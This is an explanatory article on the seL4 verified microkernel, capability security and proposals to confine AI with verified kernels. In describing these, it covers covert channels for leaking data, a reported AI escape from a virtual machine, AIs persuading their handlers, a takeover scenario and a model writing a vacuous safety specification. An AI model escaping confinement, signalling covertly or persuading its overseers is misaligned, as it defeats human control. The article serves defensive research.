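# Verified capability microkernels such as seL4 as foundations for constraining AI

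## Kernels, capabilities and confinement

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel. It has a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification says, and it lets a program touch only those things for which the program holds an explicit token. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor and decides what every other program may do. Since the 2010s, people concerned about the risks of advanced AI have proposed running AI systems on top of such a kernel, so that an AI nobody fully trusts can do only what someone has allowed it to do. The proposal builds on ideas that computer scientists worked out in the 1960s and 1970s, when they first had to run programs they did not trust on machines that many people shared.

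### What a kernel does

A processor can run code in two modes. Code in kernel mode can reach everything in the machine, including all of the memory, the disk and the network card. Ordinary applications run in user mode, where code can calculate and use the memory the kernel has allotted to it, but must request almost anything else from the kernel. When a word processor saves a document, it issues a system call, an instruction that switches the processor into kernel mode at an entry point set by the kernel. The kernel checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns control to the application.

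The kernel enforces every boundary between programs. It sets up the hardware's memory tables so that one program cannot read another's memory, and it refuses one user's requests to open another's files. A flaw in the kernel is therefore much worse than a flaw in a word processor. Attackers who take over a word processor get only what that program could reach, but attackers who run their own code in kernel mode can rewrite the memory tables and skip the file checks, with no software underneath to stop them. Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, whose group created seL4, argues in *The seL4 Microkernel* (2020) that such flaws are the root of many break-ins on mainstream systems.

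A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, whether or not it deserves that trust. On Linux it includes the whole kernel, roughly 20 million lines of code, because file systems, network protocols and device drivers all run in kernel mode. A bug in a webcam driver can therefore do as much damage as a bug in the code that controls access to files. A common rule of thumb, which *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) uses to make the same point, is one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. That would mean 20,000 to 60,000 bugs in the Linux kernel. Most of them are of no use to an attacker, but public vulnerability lists still show about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

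A microkernel is a kernel reduced to basic mechanisms. It isolates programs from one another, shares processor time among them and carries calls between them. A well-designed one has about ten thousand lines of code. Drivers, file systems and network software run as ordinary user-mode programs, each in its own sandbox. When an application needs a file, it calls the file-system program. The kernel carries the request and the reply, and it allows calls only at the entry points that program offers and only from callers with permission to use them. An attacker who takes over the network driver therefore gains only that driver's access.

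Heiser reports that his group examined the known Linux compromises rated "critical" and judged that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical. The group has an obvious interest in the result and was judging a system that nobody had built, so the percentages are best read as estimates, but it is hard to dispute that the design would help. A microkernel reduces how much code everybody must trust, but applications must still trust the services they use. An application that keeps its data in a file-system program depends on that program for the data, whether the program runs in user mode or kernel mode.

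### Access lists and capabilities

A flawless kernel enforces only the rules that its designers and users set, and on most computers those rules are very loose. Suppose Alice downloads a program that sorts a list of names. It needs to read one file and write another. On Linux, each file has a simple access list, a short record of what its owner, its group and everyone else may do with it. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel checks this record against the user the program is running for. Since the sorting program runs for Alice, it has all her rights. It can delete every file she owns, or read her mail and send it to a stranger, and a kernel that works exactly as designed will allow it.

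In *Paradigm Regained*, the computer security researchers Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro use the card game Solitaire as an example of a program with more authority than it needs. It needs to draw in a window and perhaps save a game, yet it "runs with all of your authority". They argue that viruses exploit this excess authority, and that the fault lies in how systems grant access, since viruses can do this without a bug in the usual sense.

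They traced the excess to how people start programs. When Alice types a copying command followed by two file names, the command receives only the names, as text. To turn a name into an open file, it must have the right to open any file she might have named. Its least authority, meaning the smallest access with which it could do its task, is therefore all of her authority over her files. On Unix systems, Alice can instead use the redirection symbols, and her command shell then opens the two files itself and hands the program two open connections. The program can do the same job with only those connections, and it keeps the rest of Alice's rights only because the system gives them to it anyway.

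A capability system makes the second way the only way. A capability is an unforgeable token, kept by the kernel, that names one object and the rights its holder has over it. The kernel does not ask on whose behalf a program is running. It allows an operation if, and only if, the program presents a capability that covers it. Alice starts the sorting program with a capability to read the list and another to write the result, and the program has no means of even referring to her photographs. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the model in 1966. (Linux has a feature that it also calls "capabilities", but that feature is closer to an access list.)

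A program can get a new token only from another program that already holds it and has a connection to the receiver. Miller and Shapiro summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Someone who knows which program holds which tokens at the start can therefore work out the furthest that any program's influence could spread. The calculation has to include indirect routes. If Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, Bob can in effect read the file. Miller and Shapiro say that Bob lacks *permission* but has *authority*. The principle of least authority, that each component gets only the access its task needs, covers this indirect access too. A program with a single token can still have a great deal of authority if the token lets it send requests to a program that has broad access and will carry them out.

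Access lists also have a weakness called the confused deputy problem, which Heiser explains with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable file. The compiler also writes to a system log that ordinary users may not touch, so it runs with more rights than Alice, an ordinary user. Alice asks it to compile something and names the system's password file as the output file. The compiler has enough rights to overwrite the password file, and it does so unless its programmer foresaw the trick. With capabilities, Alice would have to hand over a token for the output file, and she has none for the password file.

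Linux users can address the sorting-program problem by putting the program in a container, which gives it a restricted view of the machine. Heiser calls containers and similar devices heavyweight workarounds. Many of them work well enough in practice, but they still rely on the same 20 million lines of kernel code to enforce the restriction.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A program that has lost its access to files may still be able to pass on what it has learned. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of running a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller. In Lampson's example, a customer gives private data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The customer has evidence if the service gives wrong answers, but will generally see no sign if it secretly sends the data to its owner.

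Lampson listed several ways a service could leak a customer's data to its owner. The service could remember the data until its owner next called it, write it to a file in the owner's directory, put it in a temporary file that the owner reads before the job finishes, or send it in a message. It could also encode a few bits in the amount of the customer's bill, since the owner receives a copy. On a system that refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, the service could open a file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. A partner program learns the bit by trying to open the same file, and two more files serve as clocks to keep the programs in step. Neither program writes anything to the files. The service could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while the partner measures changes in the machine's speed. This signal is noisy and probably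 slow, but suitable coding can make it reliable as long as the service has any effect on the machine's performance.

He sorted these routes into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** run through anything the kernel keeps that the confined program can alter and an outsider can observe, then or later. The file trick belongs here, because whether a file is open is itself a stored fact.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
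- **Covert channels** are effects that no one meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine.

(Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too, and call the last kind timing channels.)

Lampson noted that total isolation, where a program calls no other program, would confine it, but he thought this impractical because even asking for more memory involves the kernel. He proposed instead that a confined program may call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The kernel must be trusted, and it must find and block every storage channel. He considered these channels fairly easy to block but hard to find, and saw no rigorous way to list them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For the other two kinds of channel he proposed masking, where the caller fixes in advance what the outsider will see. The customer sets the amount of the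 bill, much as on a purchase order, and the kernel slows the program down or adds pointless disk traffic until the load matches what the customer specified. Where that wastes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how many bits per second get out.

Steven Lipner replied two years later. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that system builders could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. One idea was to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, though Lipner was unsure this could work, because users also have a sense of time from outside the machine.

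Masking a legitimate channel is easy when the caller knows what the output should be, as with a bill. It is much harder when the caller runs the program to learn something new, which is the usual reason for consulting an AI. A kernel can limit who receives such an answer but cannot detect a hidden message in it.

### What proof adds to testing

Checking tokens and blocking storage channels both depend on the kernel's code being correct. Testing shows only how the code behaves on the inputs the testers chose, and an attacker looks for one they did not choose. Small size alone is not a sufficient defence. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems that use microkernels.

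In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do, and then prove that the code can do only what the specification allows. A computer checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every input, including those no tester thought of, and rules out whole classes of attack, such as those that overrun a block of memory to plant new code. It applies only to what the specification describes, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly. Verification is also laborious. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so the microkernel's small size is an advantage here too.

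seL4 was the first operating-system kernel for which anyone completed such a proof down to the code. Researchers at UNSW and NICTA, then Australia's national research centre for information technology, built it in Sydney as a member of the L4 family of microkernels, which goes back to the mid-1990s. They finished the proof on 29 July 2009, by the account in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, when they removed the last "sorry", the word that marks an assumed step in the proof checker's language. Five years later to the day, the code and the proofs became open source. The kernel now has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, and the proofs, which its maintainers update as the code changes, have grown from 200,000 lines to more than a million. Other verified kernels exist by now, but according to Heiser all of them still rely on access lists.

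### AI agents and the access they inherit

For most of seL4's history, its natural users built aircraft and military equipment. AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out actions through other software, have made the old questions about untrusted programs pressing for many more people. An agent is like Alice's sorting program with far wider abilities, and people mostly start it the same way. Grace Ableidinger of the software company Red Hat writes that an agent running on a laptop typically inherits anything its user can access, often including the network, the file system and passwords or keys held in memory (Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*). Red Hat sells a product to prevent this, but the description follows directly from how access lists work.

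Many people who want stronger isolation run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The isolation then depends on the simulating software and the real machine's kernel, which is often Linux. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that its testers saw an AI model break out of an ordinary virtual machine in 2026.

In May 2026 six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They wrote that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and that organisations should never grant one broad or unrestricted access. Their examples of excessive access are a calendar bot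 that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both mistakes are possible on seL4 too, because the kernel would honour a token for the whole calendar or for every mailbox if someone gave the agent one.

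## Proposals to confine AI with verified kernels

People who worry about powerful AI have proposed two quite different jobs for a kernel like seL4. The obvious one is to put the AI in a box, by running it on top of the kernel. The other is to harden everybody else's computers. If the machines behind banks, power grids and laptops all ran on such kernels, an AI loose on the internet would find very little it could break into. Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, a set of workshop slides, listed both among the uses of formal verification, as "AGI Containment" and "Better Computing Infrastructure". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.)

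Confining an AI requires changes only to the machines that run it, but it works only if the AI's operators choose to do it. Hardening the computers an AI might attack also protects against AIs whose owners are careless or hostile, but it requires replacing software on nearly every important computer. Formal proof is attractive for both because its guarantees do not weaken as attackers get smarter.

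Little of what these proposals describe exists yet. Kumar built a small verified box for a toy task, and *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies a small program that carries out an AI's actions. Neither runs on seL4. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a much more elaborate box but reports no prototype. seL4 is in real use, mostly for purposes unrelated to confining AI, and rebuilding the world's computers on such kernels has hardly begun.

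### Early interest at MIRI and LessWrong

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Gerwin Klein, who had led the proof of seL4. Muehlhauser then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and he wanted to know how engineers could trust highly autonomous systems. Klein described two techniques directly relevant to running an AI on seL4, though neither man proposed doing so.

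One approach is to arrange a system so that there is less to prove. If the kernel keeps two components isolated from each other, neither can influence the other and engineers can check each alone. Klein's example is a device with a log that no other program may alter. On an ordinary system, someone would have to prove either that every program with access to files leaves the log alone or that the whole file system controls access correctly. Klein would instead put a small filter between the programs and the file system, which refuses any request to write to the log and passes on the rest. The filter is easy to prove correct, provided the kernel guarantees that programs cannot bypass it.

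The other technique, which Klein's group was investigating for autonomous vehicles, uses two controllers. A complex controller drives or flies the vehicle, while a simple one, which engineers can check thoroughly, monitors whether the vehicle stays within safe limits. If it does not, the simple controller takes over, for example by landing a drone in a free spot. Klein said this would not work for everything. The technique needs a simple test for danger and a safe state to fall back on, and an AI that answers email has no obvious version of either.

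Klein said that nobody can verify that a system is safe if it can behave in truly unexpected ways, because nobody knows what it will do. He said people would have to treat it "more like you deal with people than you deal with machines". In 2014 he thought that programs that do their own reasoning were closer to science fiction than reality. His argument counts against proving that an AI is safe, but much less against confining one, because that proof covers the confinement rather than the AI's behaviour.

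That June, 34 days before seL4 became open source, participants on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, discussed using it to confine AI. The short thread was called *[LINK] seL4, secure operating system kernel is being open-sourced*. One participant wrote that a provably correct version of Amoeba, an older research operating system that makes a network of machines behave like one, would turn seL4 into "the perfect base for a boxed AI software stack". Someone objected that such systems are only proven to work as specified. The specification might be insecure, or the system might leak information through a side channel, such as how long a calculation takes. The reply was that the proof still greatly reduces the room for attack, since the only bugs left are those in the specification.

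That last claim goes too far, because a hardware side channel exists whether or not a specification mentions it. But the reply is right that a proof leaves an attacker far fewer places to look for flaws. The thread was only a few lines long and produced no design.

### A verified box for a toy AI

Kumar's 2018 box illustrates the point about specifications. It is for an oracle, an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Kumar pointed out that answers can still do harm, for example by exploiting a flaw in the computers that process them or tricking the people who read them. An AI that earns more reward when its answers have effects has a reason to give such answers. The box therefore uses a scheme devised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which the AI earns reward only for answers that nobody sees.

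The toy task is to factor a number *n* that is the product of two primes. After the AI answers, the box draws a random character to choose between two equally likely outcomes. It either prints the answer and gives no reward, or erases the answer and gives a reward of one if the two numbers multiply to *n*. The AI can therefore gain nothing from what people do with a printed answer, and its best policy is to answer correctly in case the box erases the answer. The box rejects anything that is not a pair of numbers. Kumar used CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof, to prove that the machine code, the instructions the processor runs, meets this specification.

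The whole specification takes about ten lines and has gaps, though these do not affect the soundness of the proof. The reward test on the slide checks only whether the two numbers multiply to *n*, so the useless answer "1 and *n*" would pass unless the step that reads the answer rejects it. The box also prints answers without checking them, so the two numbers could carry a message. Under Armstrong's scheme the AI has no incentive to send one, but the box then relies on the AI's incentives, which people who build boxes want to avoid.

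Kumar described containment as useful for experiments on early forms of AGI and as a fallback, and "not a complete solution to control".

### Guillotine: separate processors and physical cut-offs

James Mickens, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and two other computer scientists make the more pessimistic assumption that the AI is malicious and will study its sandbox to find a way out. They think their field has neglected this problem. They propose a hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines and controls what each one can access.

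On an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same processor cores, and each leaves traces in the caches, the small fast memories inside the processor. An attacker can often read those traces by timing its own operations. Guillotine would instead run the AI and the hypervisor on separate cores, each group with its own memory, and the AI's cores would have no wires leading to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the AI, read and alter its memory, wipe its caches or cut its power. They would also lock the AI's memory so that the AI could not write new program code for itself, which the paper describes as a route to runaway self-improvement.

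The AI would have to write a request into shared memory and signal a hypervisor core to use a network, disk or graphics processor. That core would examine the request and, if it is reasonable, operate the device itself. Mickens and colleagues call each such channel a port, and define it as a capability that the hypervisor grants for one device. seL4 also controls access through capabilities. Mickens and colleagues say the hypervisor should have a formal proof of correctness, and cite seL4 as evidence that such proofs are possible.

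seL4 and Guillotine differ mostly in the hardware they need. seL4 uses the protection in existing chips to separate programs that share a processor. Guillotine needs chips that nobody makes, in casings that would show tampering. This design avoids many of the side channels between the AI and its overseer, which a kernel on shared cores has to counter by other means.

The design also extends well beyond the processor. It has six levels of isolation:

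1. **Standard**: the AI uses its ports under the usual supervision.
2. **Probation**: the hypervisor restricts the ports or logs more of what passes through them.
3. **Severed**: the AI loses every port, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it.
4. **Offline**: the power goes off and switches physically disconnect the cables.
5. **Decapitation**: the cables suffer damage, and someone must replace them before the AI can run again.
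6. **Immolation**: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines.

Seven administrators control how strictly the Guillotine hypervisor confines an AI. Any three can make the level stricter, but relaxing it takes five. An AI that had persuaded four of them could neither loosen its restrictions nor prevent the other three from tightening them. The hypervisor can move to a stricter level by itself but not to a looser one, and if it loses contact with the administrators' console, everything goes offline. Mickens and colleagues want governments to require dangerous models to run on such systems. Each hypervisor would identify itself to every computer it contacted and refuse to connect to another Guillotine hypervisor, so that confined AIs could not improve one another.

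The physical cut-offs have no counterpart in seL4. They are a sensible precaution, since they would still work if a proof turned out to rest on a false assumption. The weak spot is the decision to use them, which depends on a "misbehavior detector" noticing that the AI has gone wrong. The paper treats this detector as a black box, yet counts it as part of the trusted computing base. It sketches some candidates, such as monitoring the model's internal activity or filtering its outputs, but a correctness proof for the hypervisor would not cover any of these. seL4 avoids the problem because it doesn't judge behaviour, but it would therefore let a rogue AI misuse any capability it had been granted.

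### Proving the software between an AI and the world

An AI agent acts through a framework, ordinary software that turns the model's output into a file read, a web request or a payment. Moon and Varshney set out to verify this software, but not the AI itself. Their proof treats the AI as a procedure whose code is unspecified and which may return any action the framework's interface can express. The proof then has to show that the framework keeps to its safety policy for every possible sequence of actions, whether the AI is honest, broken or far more intelligent than its makers.

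seL4's proof has the same logic one layer further down, with system calls in place of the AI's actions. The structure is similar too. Both proofs use refinement, which means showing that everything a detailed version of a program can do is something a simpler specification allows.

Moon and Varshney write the policy as a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), where *s* is the state of the framework before a step, *a* the AI's action, *e* the effect that the framework produces and *s′* the state afterwards. They first prove that a simple model of the framework satisfies the policy for every possible sequence of actions. Then they prove that a more detailed model starts in a state matching the simple model's, and that each of its steps has a matching step in the simple model with the same action. Finally, they prove that whenever the simple step satisfies its policy, the detailed step satisfies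 the corresponding one. Together, these results show that no action by the AI can make the detailed model violate the policy. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Dafny's compiler then produces executable Python code.

PocketFlow, the framework Moon and Varshney verified, is deliberately minimal, with only four kinds of action in its interface. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and run only for a limited number of steps. They leave open whether the method will scale to frameworks with dozens of action types. The policy cannot prevent lies or manipulation in what the agent writes, because it applies to actions and not to the meaning of text.

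The most important condition, called effect exclusivity, is that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the verified interface. If the agent finds another route, such as a bug in Python or the operating system, the theorem does not apply. A careless interface can also make the theorem worthless. For example, an action that runs any command the agent types would let everything through.

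Moon and Varshney recommend running a sandbox underneath, such as Docker or a similar product, to block routes around the interface. They rank sandboxing, including the kind that uses capabilities, as offering only the assurance that comes from testing. That is fair for products that rely on the Linux kernel, but not for a sandbox whose kernel has a proof. seL4 looks like a good kernel for such a sandbox. It could run the agent with a single token, for sending requests to the framework, so that the agent had no other way out. Moon and Varshney do not propose this combination, and the Python code under the framework would still be unproved.

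Moon and Varshney used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 to write the proofs, which Dafny checked in a few seconds for each path through the program. A model that writes a specification for existing code may only describe what the code already does, and proving that the code meets such a specification does not show that it is safe. The step that wrote the safety property therefore normally had no access to the code. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran a version that did have access, on an agent that looks things up in documents before it answers. Their template for safety properties had no field for what this agent did. The model noticed the mismatch and left the nearest field empty, so the safety rule for that field held because there was nothing for it to apply to. The proof passed Dafny and three further checks meant to catch bad specifications. It was correct, but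 the agent's behaviour on that point went unmonitored, which illustrates the LessWrong objection.

### Hardening the rest of the world

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) proposed a different plan, based on the point that a box confines only the AIs that someone puts in it. The paper was written for the Foresight Institute, a California non-profit concerned with emerging technologies. Mark Miller also co-wrote *Paradigm Regained*, which argued for capabilities.

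Even if the first AGI is confined in an impenetrable box, they argue, knowledge of how to build one will spread quickly, and some people will build their own and release them. A released AGI will often find flaws in the systems it encounters and invent ways to exploit them. It will then be limited only by the rules that other computers enforce, and those rules are only as strong as the software underneath. A world that is safe from AGI must therefore be safe from cyberattack. They call trustworthy computer security a prerequisite for everything else they propose.

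Peterson and colleagues care more about securing the boundaries between AIs than about confining any one AI. They would prefer many AIs, working for different people and holding one another in check, much as institutions do under a constitution. They oppose building a single superintelligence with the right goals, because they think philosophers will not settle those goals in time and that one benevolent ruler is a bad aim in any case. For their plan to work, no AI should be able to take over another's computer. Secure kernels would have roughly the role that property and contract law have among people, making it hard to get anything from others except by asking.

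They say that most of the necessary techniques, including capabilities, have been known since the 1960s and 1970s. They name seL4 as "our best example" of an operating system kernel that seems to be secure, citing its proof and its survival of an attack by professional testers. Their key claim is that formal security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence, so if people can build truly secure systems before AGI arrives, those systems should still be secure afterwards.

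This holds only as far as the proof's assumptions do. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that seL4's security rests on some "counterfactual assumptions", such as an accurate formal model of the hardware. A manufacturer could also build a trapdoor into a chip, perhaps on a government's orders, and no proof about software can defend against that. Peterson and colleagues suggest loading an openly published processor design, with its own proof, onto reprogrammable chips in a layout that varies randomly between chips, so that no single trapdoor would work on most of them. But they expect this to run at least ten times slower than ordinary chips and consider it "hopelessly unadoptable". A cleverer attacker cannot break a valid proof, but it may be better at finding where the real machine departs from the model.

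They are less convincing on persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that a superintelligence on secure hardware, able to communicate only by text, might talk its handlers into releasing it. Peterson and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they say such gullibility does not seem plausible and suggest experiments. Hardening a computer does not remove the problem, because people still hold its tokens and can hand them over.

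In a later book the three authors concede this, noting that phishing works on capabilities as well as on passwords. The book also explains more fully why they trust software boundaries so much. Enough force will break any physical wall, whereas a software boundary can be perfect, although nobody can ever be certain that a particular one is. Repeating an attack on software also takes almost no money or effort, so attackers will eventually find every flaw that is exposed to the internet. The danger does not depend on superintelligence, because human criminals can already do each of the things the AI does in one well-known takeover story. It copies itself onto thousands of insecure machines, assembles them into a network under its control, and steals or extorts money.

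The paper also says that a secure kernel is far from sufficient, because the software on top of it will have flaws of its own. It proposes applying least authority at every scale, between companies, between programs and between the parts of a single program. It represents the total risk as the area of a square, with each finer level of restriction removing a ninth of what remains. After *n* levels the fraction left is (8/9)ⁿ, which is about 31% after ten levels and approaches zero as *n* grows. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and the paper acknowledges that even its best case falls short of it, because old software will have to keep running inside confinement boxes. A box can protect everything outside it but cannot protect the old software from its own flaws.

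Heiser has presented seL4 and its proofs in a Foresight Institute seminar. In March 2026 the institute gave Heiser and Rob Sison a grant to connect proofs about user-mode components to seL4's specifications, according to *TS News*, the news page of Heiser's group, Trustworthy Systems. The work is part of a project to extend verification from the kernel to all of LionsOS, an operating system the group builds on seL4. In July Sison gave an introductory talk on seL4 at the institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* in Berlin, which brought together about 80 researchers, engineers and funders. The workshop's aims included defence systems in which AI finds vulnerabilities and writes formal proofs, to keep pace with attackers who also use AI.

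## How seL4 grants and withdraws access

An AI running on seL4 can do only what its capabilities allow. Confining it therefore depends on who holds which capabilities, how they got them and who can take them away. seL4 itself manages only about ten kinds of object, which do not include users, files or network connections.

### Objects, slots and checks

The objects that matter most are these:

- A thread is a running sequence of instructions. The kernel keeps its state in a record called a thread control block.
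- An address space is the set of memory locations a thread can reach, stored in the tables that the processor consults at every memory access.
- A frame is a block of physical memory. A program can read or write it once someone has mapped it into the program's address space.
- An endpoint is a meeting point where one thread hands a short message to another. Whichever arrives first waits.
- A notification is a set of flags that one thread raises and another waits for, with no message attached.
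- A capability table is a row of slots, each of which is empty or holds one capability. (seL4's own name for it is CNode.)

seL4 keeps capabilities outside a program's own memory, in tables that only the kernel can write to, so the program cannot alter them directly. The program refers to a capability by the address of its slot in the table, which is a plain number. A program can make up any number, but the kernel looks it up in that program's own table, so a guess can only find a capability the program already holds.

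A slot can also hold a capability to another table, in which case the address works like a path. The *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) gives the example of the hexadecimal address 00F06000, where each table has 256 slots and a guard, a fixed prefix that the address must match. The kernel reads from the left. The first 0 matches the first table's guard, and 0F selects its slot 15, which leads to a second table. The next 0 matches that table's guard, and 60 selects slot 96. This slot holds something other than a table, so the search ends and the kernel ignores the remaining digits.

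Every system call names a capability in this way, except the one a thread uses to give up the rest of its turn on the processor. If the capability is for an endpoint, the kernel carries the message to another thread. For other objects, the kernel treats the message as an instruction, for example to suspend a thread. Before doing anything, it checks that the slot holds a capability, that the object supports the operation and that the capability includes the necessary right.

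seL4 capabilities can carry four access rights. On an endpoint, Read allows receiving, Write allows sending, and Grant allows the sender to attach capabilities to its messages. GrantReply is a weaker form of Grant that only lets the receiver reply. On a frame, Read and Write determine how a program may map the memory. Some capabilities, such as those to thread control blocks, have no rights to take away. Whoever holds one can stop the thread, change its registers or give it a different address space, so designers have to be careful about handing these out.

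The kernel refuses requests in different ways. A thread that calls an endpoint without the Write right gets an error. If it only sends a message, without waiting for an answer, the kernel drops the message and does not tell the thread, because it is not allowed to reply to a plain send. If a thread calls through an empty slot, the kernel treats this as a fault. It pauses the thread and sends a description of what happened to a fault handler, which is another thread chosen in advance.

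### Memory that starts out untyped

When a machine starts, seL4 sets aside the memory it needs for its own code and fixed data. It then gives the first program capabilities to all the rest. This memory is *untyped*, meaning it has no use yet. An untyped capability permits one operation, Retype, which turns part of the block into objects or into smaller untyped blocks. To create a thread, a program must supply the memory for the thread control block from an untyped block it holds. From then on, only the kernel can read or write that memory. Frames are the only objects whose contents programs can use directly.

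On most systems, the kernel allocates memory for itself as programs make requests, so a program that makes enough requests can exhaust the kernel's pool of memory. seL4 has no such pool. A program can make the kernel use more memory only by supplying that memory from its own share, which Heiser describes as the core of how seL4 protects availability. This also helps with Lampson's confinement problem, because programs with separate untyped blocks can't signal to each other by using up and releasing memory in a common pool.

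Retyping would be dangerous if the same bytes could belong to two objects at once. A program with a frame that overlapped a thread control block could change the kernel's records by writing to its own memory. The kernel therefore keeps a watermark showing how much of each untyped block is in use, and places new objects only above it. The kernel resets the watermark to the start of the block only when no capability to any object in the block remains, and it clears the memory before reuse.

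seL4 controls access to hardware devices in the same way. A network card's control registers appear to the processor as memory addresses, and seL4 provides them as a special kind of untyped memory that can become frames but not kernel objects. A network driver has these frames in its address space and a capability to handle the card's interrupts. A program with neither cannot address the card.

### Copying, marking and passing on

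A program can copy a capability into another slot, or "mint" a copy that has fewer rights. It can never add rights. If a program requests more rights than the original has, the kernel makes a copy with the original's rights and does not return an error. Both operations act on capability tables, so the program needs a capability to the table concerned. A program without a capability to its own table can use the capabilities it has, but cannot copy or rearrange them.

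Minting can also attach a badge, a number chosen by whoever mints the copy, to an endpoint capability. The kernel delivers the badge with every message sent through that copy, and the copy's holder cannot remove or change it. A mail program can therefore serve many clients through a single endpoint and identify which one sent each request, without using passwords or trusting the message's contents.

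Programs can also send capabilities in messages. The sender needs the Grant right on the endpoint, and the receiver must have named a free slot for the capability, which requires access to a capability table. The receiver gets a copy and the sender keeps its own. If the sender lacks Grant, the words of the message arrive but the capability does not. seL4 thereby enforces the rule that Miller and Shapiro summarized as connectivity begetting connectivity. A designer can also keep the rule from applying to one program by giving it channels without Grant and no access to its own table. That program then cannot gain capabilities unless another program with power over it adds them.

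A thread that receives a request needs a way to reply, but permanent access to the sender would often be excessive. When a thread makes a call, the kernel therefore gives the receiver a reply capability that works only once. The caller must have the Grant or GrantReply right for the kernel to create this capability. Without either right, the message is still sent, but the kernel suspends the caller, which cannot receive a reply.

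### Revoking what was given

The kernel records which capabilities came from which in what the manual calls the capability derivation tree. Objects made from an untyped block are its children, and copies and minted versions of a capability are children of the original. Revoke deletes everything derived from a capability, whichever tables the copies are in, but leaves the capability itself in place. The holder of the original does not need to find the copies or ask anyone to return them.

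For most objects, the tree records only one generation of copies. If a system's supervisor gives Bob's program a copy of a capability and that program makes another for Carol's, the kernel records both as children of the supervisor's original. The supervisor can therefore revoke them together, but Bob's program cannot take back Carol's copy by using Revoke on Bob's.

Endpoint and notification capabilities have an extra level of derivation for badges. A badged capability can have copies of its own, so the supervisor can revoke badge 17 and all its copies without affecting the client with badge 18. Untyped capabilities can form derivation chains of any length, so a manager can remove a whole subsystem in one step. If the manager gives a program one untyped block and the program builds everything it needs from that block, revoking the manager's original capability destroys everything the program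 built.

seL4 destroys an object when its last capability is deleted. A revoke operation can stop partway if it deletes the thread running it or the table slot it is working from. Grosvenor and Walker recommend designing systems so that this cannot happen.

### Processor time as a capability

In its ordinary configuration, seL4 gives each thread one of 256 priorities and always runs the highest-priority thread that is ready. A high-priority thread that never pauses can keep all lower-priority threads from running. The mixed-criticality configuration (MCS) manages processor time more like memory. A thread can run only if it has a scheduling context, an object that holds a budget *b* and a period *p*. The thread may then run for at most *b* microseconds out of every *p*.

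Heiser gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of computing every 100 milliseconds, on a machine that must also respond to a network card. The card's driver has to interrupt the loop to avoid losing data, but a faulty driver must not take over the processor. A budget of 2 microseconds in every 10 limits the driver to a fifth of the processor's time, which leaves 80 milliseconds in each 100, four times what the loop needs.

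The limit holds over any stretch of time because the kernel returns used time piece by piece. If the driver runs for 1 microsecond at time 0 and another at time 6, it gets the first back at time 10 and the second at time 16. It therefore cannot use up one budget at the end of a period and a fresh one straight afterwards.

A new scheduling context has no budget, and a program needs a separate control capability to give it one. At the start, only the first program has these capabilities, one for each processor core. A budget limits a thread's processor time but does not guarantee it. The kernel does not check that the budgets add up to less than the whole processor, and a thread with time left still waits while a higher-priority one runs.

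If a mail program used its own time budget to serve everyone, one demanding client could starve the others. Under MCS, a service can instead be passive, with no time of its own, and run on the caller's scheduling context until it replies. The caller has to trust the service, since a service that never replies never gives the time back. The proof that the kernel's code handles MCS correctly is unfinished, and Heiser expects it in 2027.

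### Writing down who starts with what

All of this depends on someone handing out the first capabilities correctly. Andrew Boyton writes in his doctoral thesis, *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel*, that programmers usually write this set-up code by hand, and that the work is tedious and error-prone. seL4 also requires a lot of it. Heiser estimates that even a simple system with five components and one Linux guest needs hundreds if not thousands of kernel objects.

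Microkit, a small framework for building systems on seL4, lets a designer describe a system in a short text file. The file lists protection domains, memory regions with each domain's permissions for them, and channels. A protection domain is an isolated program with its own address space, capability table, thread, scheduling context and notification, as Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 Microkit* explains. Each channel joins exactly two domains, and a domain can refer to another only through a channel between them. There can be at most 63 domains, and all of them exist from the start. This suits a car or an aircraft better than a desktop computer, where people often install new programs.

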